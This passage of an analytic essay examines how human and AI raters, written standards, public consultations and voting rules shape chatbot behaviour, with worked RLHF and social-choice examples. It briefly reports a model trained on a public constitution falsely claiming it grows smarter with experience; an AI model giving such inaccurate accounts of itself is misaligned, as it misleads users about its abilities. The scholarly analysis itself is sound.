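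AI judges also measure the results. OpenAI's automated tests scored the updated GPT-5 as 92% compliant with the company's own taxonomies on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, up from 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. This improvement can't be compared with the clinicians' finding of 39% fewer undesirable answers, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o.

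The best check on an AI judge is to have people rate the same answers. Borgohain and Mariathas report that on HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, between 55% and 75% of the time. That is good enough for many purposes, but two AI judges can each agree with physicians 70% of the time and differ in which physicians they agree with.

AI judges also look better when researchers compare them with an average of experts' ratings. In *What Users Cannot See*, the judges' agreement with the mean of the two experts ranged from 0.63 to 0.72, while the experts agreed with each other at only 0.40 on whether an answer endorsed the user. The study warns against concluding that the judges were better than the experts. Averaging removes some of each expert's individual variation, so the average is easier to match than either expert alone.

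### For and against written standards

The strongest practical argument for a written standard with an AI judge is consistency. The judge can apply the same rule to a million answers without tiring, and can relabel them all in days if the developer changes the rule. If the standard is public, Ruth could also quote the sentence about respecting people's right to decide and ask whether it covers the mother, and the company that signed the document would be responsible for answering her.

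These advantages are greatest when the published text itself determines the labels. A taxonomy or a prompt for the judge may be much more specific than the public document. OpenAI's post describes its taxonomies only in general terms, so a reader can't tell from it where OpenAI draws the line between healthy use and emotional reliance.

Interpretation is a harder problem. Suppose the people who wrote the rules meant "people's right to decide for themselves" to include the mother, but one human rater in five applies the phrase only to the daughter. A majority vote of five randomly chosen raters will get this wrong about 6% of the time. An AI judge that applies the phrase only to the daughter will probably make the same mistake in nearly every conversation about an ageing parent, and its perfect consistency will make the labels look reliable. How the judge fills such gaps will also depend on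 values that come from its base model rather than from the people who wrote the rules.

Developers can test for this by rewording a rule without changing its meaning and seeing whether the judge's choices change. They can also have the people who wrote the rules label a few hundred contested answers, then compare those labels with the judge's. Neither test would be expensive, since each needs only a small number of answers.

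Few people write these documents, and even careful thinkers can be influenced by the case they have just considered. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants whether harming one person to save several is better or worse when the harm is face to face. Of the philosophers who had just judged the Drop case, 32% said it was better, compared with 22% of those who had just judged Push. Non-philosophers showed no detectable effect. Similarly, an author may write a different rule about families after reading about a neglected old woman than after reading about an exhausted carer. Drafting from many cases, with several authors who see them in different orders, would reduce this risk, and inviting the public to contribute might too. Comparing the judge's labels with the authors' own cannot reduce it, because if the authors never thought about the mother, neither set of labels will reflect her situation.

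## Affected communities and the wider public

People who write rules without thinking about the mother will overlook her, so a developer might ask people in her position. One argument for doing so is that people who live with a harm notice things about it that others miss. Another is that chatbots affect everyone, so the public has a right to decide how they behave. AI Frontiers' commentary *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025) makes the second argument, that citizens rather than corporations should decide what "aligned" means.

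The two arguments lead to different samples. Suppose one adult in 200 lives in a care home. A representative sample of 1,000 adults will include about five residents, too few to teach a developer much about life there. Under the argument from knowledge, the developer should recruit 50 residents and hardly anyone else. Even if only one of them mentions that staff discuss her as if she weren't in the room, the developer has learned something. But the 50 have no authority over a chatbot that everybody uses. Under the argument from rights, every adult should have the same chance of being sampled, so five residents in 1,000 is the right number.

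Another reason to consult the mother is that the daughter's decision is about the mother's life. She should have a say in it whether or not she knows anything special about care homes, but that doesn't make her a representative of other people's mothers.

### What disabled people noticed

For *I wouldn't say offensive but* (2023), Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues held 19 online focus groups with 56 disabled adults, usually three to a group. Each participant received $450 for about three hours. A moderator gave a chatbot an opening such as "Tell me a story about a person with disabilities doing their job", then asked the group what assumptions about disability they saw in the story and whether it could offend anyone. Participants took turns steering the rest of the conversation, and later assessed conversations from other groups.

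Participants rarely called the chatbot's replies offensive or toxic. Instead, they recognised stereotypes from their own lives and from the media, such as the disabled person who exists to inspire everyone else, or the non-disabled helper who comes to the rescue. Three of the survey questions came from earlier work on toxicity and asked whether a reply was toxic, hateful or insulting. In a pilot, the researchers' colleagues reported stereotypes more often than any of these, so the researchers added questions about stereotypes, misinformation and how well the reply represented disability. Many of these replies would have looked harmless if the survey had used only the original questions.

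*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) gives sharper examples. Its authors work at Microsoft, where workshops with more than 100 disabled people helped produce a list of 12 kinds of harm. The team then put 175 prompts to three models. A blind person who asks how to cook an egg may get instructions to touch a hot pan. Someone with agoraphobia who asks what could go wrong outdoors gets a thorough list, which feeds the fear. Both answers are polite and do what the user asked. Two automated classifiers flagged only 1% and 2% of the responses that the annotators had judged harmful. The test was hardly fair, since one classifier was built to detect hate speech, but a developer who relied on them would have missed nearly all of the harmful responses.

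It is less clear whether AI judges could replace disabled raters. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), a study with 190 participants, found that AI systems rated comments as less toxic than disabled people did. But *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) reports that disabled participants agreed as much with GPT-4o's annotations of ableist language as with those of trained members of the disability community. Models may be able to spot a harm once people have described it well, but that doesn't mean they would have identified it without that description.

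### From discussion to rules

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) used focus groups to write rules for a chatbot. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, recruited 44 people from four groups with a history of marginalisation in the United States: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Each community had two 90-minute sessions.

Experts on abuse against each group first listed typical themes. A DeepMind language model wrote conversations on those themes, playing both the user and the chatbot, and the researchers picked six to ten ambiguous ones for each session. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's answers were, discussed them with a moderator, and rated them again. Two researchers turned the comments into rules. For example, when a participant said an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that the chatbot should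 not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They merged similar rules, and outside experts checked the wording against what participants had said. The final list had 38 rules.

The researchers then sorted these rules into ten categories, along with three lists of rules that developers had written for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. A rule could fall into more than one category, so the percentages below are shares of all the classifications in a list.

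| Kind of rule | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Be impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Be helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Be factual | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Respect human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

Part of the difference comes from the conversations participants saw. The researchers had left out very toxic ones, partly to spare people's feelings, and people who see no threats have little reason to propose a rule against them. All the themes concerned demeaning speech about a group, so participants may care about privacy even though no rule covers it.

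The emphasis on impartiality is also hard to attribute to marginalisation. Bergman and colleagues conjecture that people whose testimony others often dismiss have a special reason to want careful, even-handed answers. But they had no comparison group, and a broad sample of Americans also stressed impartiality when Anthropic asked them for rules. Impartiality may be something the public wants and developers had neglected.

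The participants' specific observations are stronger evidence for the argument from knowledge. In one conversation, the chatbot explained that African Americans are underrepresented in technology because fewer have computers and internet access. A participant called this "partly correct" but pointed out that state administrations do not give Black schools the same services. In another conversation, the chatbot told an applicant from rural Southeast Asia that five years in industry made him ineligible for a scholarship, and a participant worried that the applicant would give up on further study. A rater without such experience could easily have approved both answers as factual and polite.

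### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic's experiment with public input fits the argument from rights better. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company and an outside organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked 1,002 American adults to help write a constitution for an AI judge to apply. A survey company matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and geography, but could not match it by race.

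Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

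To choose among these, software sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement then received a score for group-aware consensus:

$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

A statement's score is the product of the estimated agreement rates in each group. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 77% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74.

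The researchers accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This set the threshold at 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each (√0.723 ≈ 0.85). They then merged overlapping statements and rewrote the resulting set as 75 instructions, most of which begin "Choose the response that".

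*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The objection would be stronger against a simple vote, since here a third of the participants can block a statement that the other two-thirds strongly support. But the formula protects only minorities whose votes are distinctive enough to form a separate group, so it would not protect five care-home residents scattered across two large groups.

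The high threshold is a bigger problem for contested values. The constitution omits a statement that put the common good above individual preferences and another that put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare, because neither had enough support across the groups. A statement that children should care for their ageing parents would probably have failed too. Huang and colleagues report little polarisation and hope that public participation could transcend partisan divides. But, as with "harmless", agreeing that an AI should be respectful or truthful resolves few hard cases.

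The principles for a shared model should arguably be ones that nearly everyone accepts, which is a good reason for the threshold to keep divisive statements out of a constitution. But the daughter still needs an answer, and the researchers acknowledge that they left the trade-off to the model when principles conflict.

### What the public's rules changed

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its standard one, using the same data, settings and random seed. The models scored almost equally on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories.

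Raters who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, they slightly preferred the standard model, by 22 points on the Elo scale familiar from chess. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model in other units, and 22 points means a win rate of about 53%:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-22/400}} \approx 0.53$$

Huang and colleagues take these results as support for public participation. The results show that a company can train a usable model on rules from the public, but the fall in bias can't be attributed to participation itself, because the constitutions also differed in length, wording and how often they repeated an idea. Bias fell comparatively far for disability, and the public constitution has a principle about accessibility that the standard one lacks. A developer could easily copy that principle without consulting the public. If the public has a right to decide a model's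 rules, that right holds even when those rules make the model slightly worse.

The public model's survey answers were also two to three percentage points less similar to those of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers attributed this to the model refusing more often to give a political opinion. This makes some sense, since people who hold strong opinions may still not want a chatbot to have any.

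Some individual principles had poor effects. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to become smarter with more data, while the standard model correctly said that it did not change with experience. The public constitution favours answers that show "learning from mistakes and improvement", but it also requires truthfulness in several places. The researchers wrote their prompts to bring out differences between the models, so this example does not show how common such conflicts are. They also had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. According to *C3AI* (2025), researchers had still not investigated by early 2025 how far such models follow a specific principle.

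Under the accessibility principle, an AI judge must choose the response "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". The judge could follow this principle and still choose the hot-pan answer, which does adapt a recipe for a blind cook. The general public can want a chatbot to serve disabled people well without knowing what that involves, so a developer may need to sample both the public and disabled people.

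*Chain of Alignment* (2024) divides the work this way, but with experts in place of affected people. A representative sample of Americans contributed more than 1,000 statements about the outcomes a chatbot should achieve or avoid, and the values that should limit how it does so. Experts then helped develop rules. No participant could vote on every statement, so the researchers' measure of "public will" combines actual votes with predictions of the missing ones.

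### Ranking answers against OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that asked people to judge answers instead of principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all had to read English. Each reviewed five to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For every prompt, they ranked four answers, explained the ranking, and wrote criteria for a good answer. One answer came from GPT-4o, and OpenAI generated the other three to reflect different realistic opinions. Showing people answers avoids a weakness that Huang and colleagues saw in their own method, which gave participants no examples of how a principle would affect a model's behaviour.

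To check whether participants' rankings matched its Model Spec, OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 rank the same answers by applying the Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The nearly 80% agreement between people and the model's rankings may overstate the Spec's contribution. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. A simple control would be to have the same model rank the answers without the Spec. If people still agreed with its rankings nearly 80% of the time, the Spec would account for little of the agreement.

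OpenAI used both a reasoning model and a researcher to turn disagreements into amendments. The model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to participants'. The researcher read people's explanations and drafted changes by hand. This was slower, but it showed that participants would value an answer that picked up indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the model had missed.

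OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. Some only clarified the Spec, while others would have changed its principles. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. It reasonably argues that it shouldn't simply follow the rankings, because a participant judging one political message is thinking of one reader and can't see whether a permissive rule would let somebody manipulate people on a huge scale. But the company also says that proposals to change higher-level rules are less likely to succeed. It did not show participants the final proposals, so they couldn't correct its interpretation of their views.

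### What discussion could add

Participants in both companies' projects worked alone. Bergman and colleagues expect discussion to help people understand their own preferences and learn from one another, and Huang and colleagues think it could produce a more considered public view. For example, someone might vote for a rule that chatbots should encourage people to look after their parents, then qualify it after hearing from a woman who looked after hers for six years.

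*Envisioning Communities* (2021) favours discussion for another reason. With good moderation, people with very different worldviews may find decisions that each can accept for their own reasons. The philosopher John Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. On the care-home question, Ruth and Martin might never agree about duty, but both could accept that the chatbot should ask what the mother wants.

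Discussion can also spread the opinion of whoever speaks most confidently. Gadiraju and colleagues kept their groups to about three people partly to limit groupthink. Bergman and colleagues had participants give their second ratings anonymously, which at least makes it easier to disagree with the group. Comparing ratings from before and after a discussion would show how much people changed their answers, but a developer would need their reasons to know whether they had learned something or simply given in to the group.

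### Which public?

In *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026), an essay about a workshop she ran at Berkeley in August, Jessica Dai points out that who is asked also determines which concerns look important. She contrasts users of a product with people who answer polls or take part in paid studies. One speaker at the workshop showed polls in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A company that treats its users as the public will therefore hear from people who already like its products.

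Anthropic's sample had a milder form of this bias. To take part, people had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. The researchers added these screening questions because pilots without them attracted nonsense submissions. The reason is understandable, but the mother would probably have been screened out, even though a chatbot may influence where she spends the rest of her life.

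Dai writes that academic studies typically offer up to $10 an hour, below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that the people at her workshop were unsure how this pay affects who takes part. She thinks polls are useful for coarse judgements of the public mood, but probably not for precise figures.

A sample of a thousand Americans who follow the news about AI is imperfect, but it is closer to the public than a handful of employees, which is usually the alternative. Huang and colleagues do not claim to have captured the will of the American public, let alone anyone else's. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the more basic objection that every approach to alignment relies on some narrow target and can misrepresent the communities outside it, as even a better sample of Americans could misrepresent people in Manila.

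### Who speaks for a community?

Small groups of affected people can be misrepresented when outsiders speak for them. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) notes that this has often happened to disabled people. Carers and relatives of autistic people, for example, may press for medical treatment, while autistic people's own wish for accommodation and less stigma goes unheard. Even a daughter who sincerely describes her mother's interests might leave out what her mother would have mentioned first.

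Even when members of a community speak for themselves, some are easier to reach than others. Of the 56 participants in Gadiraju and colleagues' study, 20 were blind but only two were deaf, and only five were 65 or older. Microsoft recruited its workshop participants through a network for disabled employees, which is unlikely to reach people whose disability keeps them out of work. The format can also exclude people, since someone with advanced dementia cannot take part in a 90-minute video call.

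This matters less than it seems for the argument from knowledge. A blind participant's objection to the hot pan is right whether or not other blind people have thought of it. But a focus group can't justify a company's move from "these participants noticed" to "the disability community wants", because the second is a claim about what most members think.

Members of a community also disagree with each other. In DisaBench, four annotators with experience of disability judged 525 responses. Two of them judged each response, and they disagreed on 27%. For responses that might express pity, agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.09). Kim and colleagues argue that this reflects real disagreement within the community, because the same guidelines produced much better agreement on physical danger. They may be right, but their pity category had only 11 prompts.

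Their way of settling these disputes is harder to defend. A fifth rater, who had tested models for harm but had no experience of disability, decided all 143 disputed cases and judged 57 harmful. The annotators had agreed that about 67 other responses were harmful, so nearly half of the final "harmful" verdicts (57 of 124) came from the one person without the experience that the project calls essential. The researchers recommend using more adjudicators in future, but they could also have recorded these cases as disputed.

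### The burden of taking part, and the agenda

People who have suffered a harm may have to keep explaining it to the people who build AI systems. *Envisioning Communities* warns that participation can become exploitative without pay, care and a lasting relationship. The projects here took some precautions. STELA paid participants $75 an hour, and Gadiraju and colleagues set their higher rate partly because the chatbot might produce distressing text. Kim and colleagues capped annotation sessions at 90 minutes and let annotators skip material that upset them.

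Protecting participants can give researchers more control over the discussion. Bergman and colleagues chose and edited the conversations in advance, partly to spare participants from reading needless abuse, which meant they also decided what people would talk about. *CALMA* (2025), which proposes another way to derive values from a community, points out this reliance on selected dialogues and predefined themes.

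Their best reply is that the themes came from outside experts, and that the moderator asked each community in its first session what was missing, so that the second session could cover it. This lets participants correct the list. But the approach still assumes that offensive speech is the right subject, and a group might care more about whether a chatbot gives them worse advice on housing or benefits.

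Microsoft gave its disabled contributors more power by leaving out any proposed harm that they did not recognise as meaningful. But a harm also had to show up in the models' responses, so the team would have left out one that people cared about but testers could not reproduce. Kim and colleagues admit that a company's employees may be drawn, perhaps unconsciously, to harms that the company can fix.

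### Does the input bind anyone?

The argument from rights, like Coyne's authority account, requires more than advice that a company can ignore. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) compared official guidance with practice and found guidance in which the aim of participation is to redistribute agency over how AI is designed.

Bergman and colleagues wrote their 38 rules to study a method, and no model was trained on them. Anthropic's participants had more influence. They were told that researchers would use the rules to instruct a chatbot directly, and after moderation their votes determined which principles went into training. But the researchers trained that model for an experiment. OpenAI asked about the standard for its actual products, where the stakes were higher, but kept the final decision. It reported changes to the Spec but did not measure whether people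 could notice a difference in the models. The company says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

A company has good reasons not to promise to adopt whatever people choose. Bergman and colleagues note that individuals do not always hold the most ethical preferences, and their consultations with experts revealed some tension between the participants' rules and legal or human-rights considerations. Constitutions limit elected parliaments for similar reasons. A company may also know about risks that participants can't see, and it will have to answer for the harm if they choose badly.

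But these reasons support limits known beforehand. A company that waits for the results and then picks the ones it likes should call the process a consultation. It could instead say at the start which safety rules are not open to change, commit to adopting any other proposal that reaches a stated level of support, and publish its reasons if it breaks the commitment. A good first question would be whether a chatbot should ask what the mother wants, since a company risks very little by letting the public decide it.

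## Combining judgements that disagree

Some raters will rank the same answers in opposite orders, whether they are employees, clinicians or members of the public, and training has to turn those rankings into one score per answer. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has compared rules for doing this since the 1950s, but developers rarely use it. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), RLHF resolves disagreement among raters only implicitly.

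### The vote inside the reward model

A reward model is given the prompt and the answer, but not the rater's identity or values, which are hidden context. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained in the standard way on data with hidden context implicitly ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

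The reason lies in the Bradley–Terry loss. For any answer *a*, the loss is lowest when

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_c)}} = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a, c)$$

where *r* is an answer's score and *p(a, c)* is the share of raters who choose *a* over *c*. The left-hand side adds up the wins that the formula predicts for *a*, and the right-hand side adds up the wins it actually had. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins, so an answer with more actual wins ends up with a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this identity back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

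Suppose 51 of 100 raters rank the care-home answers duty, balance, own life, and the other 49 rank them balance, own life, duty. Duty wins both its contests by 51 to 49, so it would win an election decided by head-to-head majorities. But all 100 raters prefer balance to own life. Over the three contests, balance collects 149 wins, duty 102 and own life 49. If duty's score is set at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.71 for balance and −0.80 for own life.

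| Contest | Raters who chose the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Duty against balance | 51% | 33% |
| Duty against own life | 51% | 69% |
| Balance against own life | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong because no set of scores fits these raters. Duty's two narrow wins imply that balance and own life deserve equal scores, yet every rater prefers balance to own life. Further training can magnify the error. In classical RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e* raised to *k* times its score, where *k* sets how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. With *k* = 5, the odds of balance over duty rise by a factor of about 35, although 51 raters preferred duty.

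The theorem assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can give each answer any score independently of the rest. The example also assumes that each rater always judges a given pair the same way. Real reward models have less freedom, since one network scores every answer to every prompt. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model, which adds up weighted features of the text, can give the lower score to an answer that every rater preferred. The model uses one set of weights for all comparisons, so fitting the others may make it get the unanimous pair wrong.

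Balance is still a defensible winner. Nobody ranked it last, and a developer who thinks the user should decide would probably be pleased. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda tends to select a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and they mention the classic complaint that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones. The more serious worry is that a small change can produce a different winner.

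### How little it takes to change the winner

If the developer leaves out the own-life answer, which nobody ranked first, duty wins by 51 to 49. If the developer keeps it but adds a copy of the duty answer with a spelling mistake, and everyone ranks the copy just below the original, duty also wins. Duty gains 100 wins over the copy and balance gains 49, so duty's total becomes 202 and balance's 198.

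Language models often produce near-copies of the same answer, so the winner can depend on how many versions of each view the model wrote. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. Someone must first decide how similar two answers have to be to count as the same, which isn't obvious when one tells the daughter to bring her mother home and another suggests hiring a carer.

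Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training and discard the split as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. Duty wins two contests, balance wins one and own life wins none, so this seemingly routine data cleaning changes the winner from balance to duty, even though the 100 people and their rankings are the same.

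Raters can also change the result by misreporting their views. If the 51 supporters of duty pretend to like balance least, duty keeps its 102 wins, own life rises to 100 and balance falls to 98. Campaigners in a public consultation might do this, but contractors paid by the hour have little reason to. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with numerical ratings. Someone who thinks an answer deserves a 3, and expects two other people to give it a 6 each, can pull the average down from 5 to 4 by reporting a 0. If the developer uses the median instead, the result is 6 either way.

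No rule avoids every problem of this kind. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets four reasonable conditions: the rule must handle any set of individual rankings, produce a complete and consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options solely by how people rank those two. Most voting rules don't meet the last condition, which is why the own-life answer can determine which of the other two wins. Conitzer and colleagues give an example of 23 imaginary voters whose rankings produce a different winner under each of three well-known rules. Developers who don't deliberately choose a rule still use one, because, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) observes, every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule.

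### When some people care more

Counting wins ignores how much people gain. Suppose 60 people each gain 1 unit of benefit from answer A and nothing from B, while 40 people each gain 3 units from B and nothing from A. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A wins by 60 to 40, and its score is about 0.41 higher. But A produces only 60 units of benefit in total, while B produces 120.

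Adding up the benefits makes sense only if a unit of benefit to one person equals a unit to another, an assumption economists have long disputed. If a researcher rescaled the benefits so that everybody's favourite answer counted as 1, A would lead by 60 to 40. The choices don't show which scale is right. The example also assumes that the aim is to maximise the total benefit, however it is shared out.

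Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that learns from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. Most users benefit slightly, but a few lose information they need to afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues also see the opposite danger, that a rule that gives more weight to intense preferences may cater to extremists.

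Inconsistency helps here. Suppose people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own benefits as the scores, so that those who feel more strongly choose more reliably. Someone who gains 1 from A will pick it 73% of the time, and someone who gains 3 from B will pick it 95% of the time. If 60% of people are in the first group and 40% are in the second, A gets only 46% of the choices, so B wins. This works even when each person chooses only once.

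Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much benefit a developer may still lose. They define the distortion of a training method as

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \; \frac{\text{best average benefit that any model could give}}{\text{average benefit from the trained model}}$$

They put everyone's benefits on a shared scale from 0 to 1 and write β for how reliably people choose the better answer. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

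$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

however many people take part. With β = 1, a person who gains 1 from one answer and nothing from the other picks the better one 73% of the time, and the limit is 1.08. With β = 5, the same person picks it 99% of the time, and the limit is about 2.5. Even the best method may then deliver only 40% of the average benefit that was possible.

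A population like the one in their proof shows why. Suppose 20% of people gain 1 from a special answer and nothing from any other, while the remaining 80% gain 0.1 from every other answer and nothing from the special one. With β = 5, the minority nearly always choose the special answer, but the majority reject it only 62% of the time, so the special answer wins about half of its comparisons. The other answers also tie with one another, so the developer sees a roughly even split in every comparison, although the special answer has an average benefit of 0.20 and the others 0.08.

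Standard RLHF does worse than this limit. For large β, its distortion is at least about twice as high, and it can grow exponentially when the developer penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in raters' comparisons, without giving answers scores.

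Nash learning's guarantee concerns the worst possible population, and the method can still produce a harsh result in an ordinary one. Raters prefer the duty answer to each of the other two care-home answers by 51 to 49, so Nash learning without a penalty for drifting from the original model would make the model give it every time, though 49 raters ranked it last. Gölz and colleagues also analyse one prompt at a time and assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy. That assumption is unlikely to hold when some raters have nursed an elderly parent and others have never thought about the subject.

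### Predicting a spread of scores

The method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation *s*. When a rater chooses *a* over *b*, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left( \frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}} \right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. A wide curve is a sign that something missing from the data affects how people judge the answer.

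The method needs only ordinary comparisons, with no information about the raters, so a developer could apply it to data it already has. The developer must still decide what is fair when choosing how to use the curves. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest judging each answer by the bottom end of its curve, such as the first percentile. An answer that most people love and some people hate then ranks below one that everybody can tolerate.

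The researchers tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, some of which raters had labelled for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They measured how much of the variation in scores the text could explain. The result was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two together, so the method detected that information was missing. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A standard reward model preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the most cautious of the new models. That model's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

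That experiment mixed two sets of instructions, and people with different values may be harder to detect. Like standard training, the method can't distinguish raters who are each torn from raters who firmly disagree with one another when each person compares a pair only once. Being cautious also favours answers that avoid the question. For example, a reply that tells the daughter to consult a professional would offend nobody and might beat all three care-home answers.

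### Putting the worst-off group first

A developer could instead train a separate reward model for each group of raters, then choose the mix of answers π that does best by whichever group fares worst:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r_g(y) \right]$$

Here *r*₉ would be the ninth group's reward, and the expectation is its average over the answers *y* that the model gives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists MaxMin-RLHF, a method of this kind, among those that make the rule for combining preferences more explicit. It adds that some links between such methods and social choice have appeared only in preprints.

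In the example with 60 and 40 people, this rule would have the model give answer A three-quarters of the time. Each person in the larger group then gains 0.75 units on average, and each person in the smaller group gains 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The total is 75 units, compared with 120 if the model always gave B. The rule ignores the sizes of the groups, so the model would behave the same way if the smaller group had only one member. Someone who thinks fairness means priority for the worst-off may accept the lower total, but giving one person with unusual tastes as much weight as everyone else combined is harder to accept.

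A method that prioritises the worst-off group requires the developer to know each rater's group or infer it from the raters' choices. It also requires scores that are comparable between groups, which pairwise choices don't provide. Adding ten to all of one group's scores fits that group's choices equally well, but it makes the group appear so well off that its scores no longer influence the result. The developer has to set each group's zero point some other way, and that decision may determine which group counts as worst-off.

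Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compare what each group gets with the best that any fixed mix of answers could give it, and they allow the model to serve different mixes to different groups. In one test, they used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served of six overlapping groups was 1.08 with their method, 1.28 with Nash learning, and 1.12 when the coffees were served at random. Nash learning improved the average outcome for the whole population but left several groups worse off than random choice would have.

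The guarantee is strongest when members of a group share a favourite. Views on family duty may divide less neatly than tastes in coffee, and studies of raters suggest that people of the same age, sex or race often don't share a favourite. A method that protects older women as a group can still fail those who disagree with most of the group.

### A jury of simulated raters

Conitzer and colleagues propose putting an explicit vote into training. The developer first trains a model ψ to predict the score that a rater with features *f*, such as her country and age, would give to answer *y* for prompt *x*. The developer then chooses *N* sets of features to represent the people whose views should count, and combines the predictions:

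$$R(x, y) = W\big(\psi(x, f_1, y), \ldots, \psi(x, f_N, y)\big)$$

The function *W* might be the average or the median, and *R* serves as the reward. The developer could also let the simulated jury vote each time a user asks a question, without training the language model further. As in Gordon and colleagues' jury learning, the jury's composition is open to inspection. A company could announce that three of its twelve jurors on care questions live in care homes, and outsiders could object that three is too few.

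The data must link ratings to facts about the raters, as PRISM does and most datasets don't. What counts as fair depends on who sits on the jury and on *W*, the rule for combining their scores. Suppose seven of twelve jurors score the duty answer 9, the other five score it 1, and all twelve score the balancing answer 6. The balancing answer has the higher average, 6 against about 5.7, but the duty answer has the higher median, 9 against 6.

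Conitzer and colleagues report no experiments with this proposal. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics barely helped to predict new raters' judgements, so a jury whose members differ only in age, gender, race and education may consist of twelve nearly identical raters. Features that describe people's values, such as value profiles, would probably work better.

Even then, a simulated care-home resident might repeat outsiders' assumptions about residents, with nobody present to correct it. In a safer version, which Conitzer and colleagues also describe, several real people rank the same answers, and the developer combines their rankings with a chosen voting rule before training. This costs more because the developer must pay a jury for every prompt.

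### Approval from opposed camps

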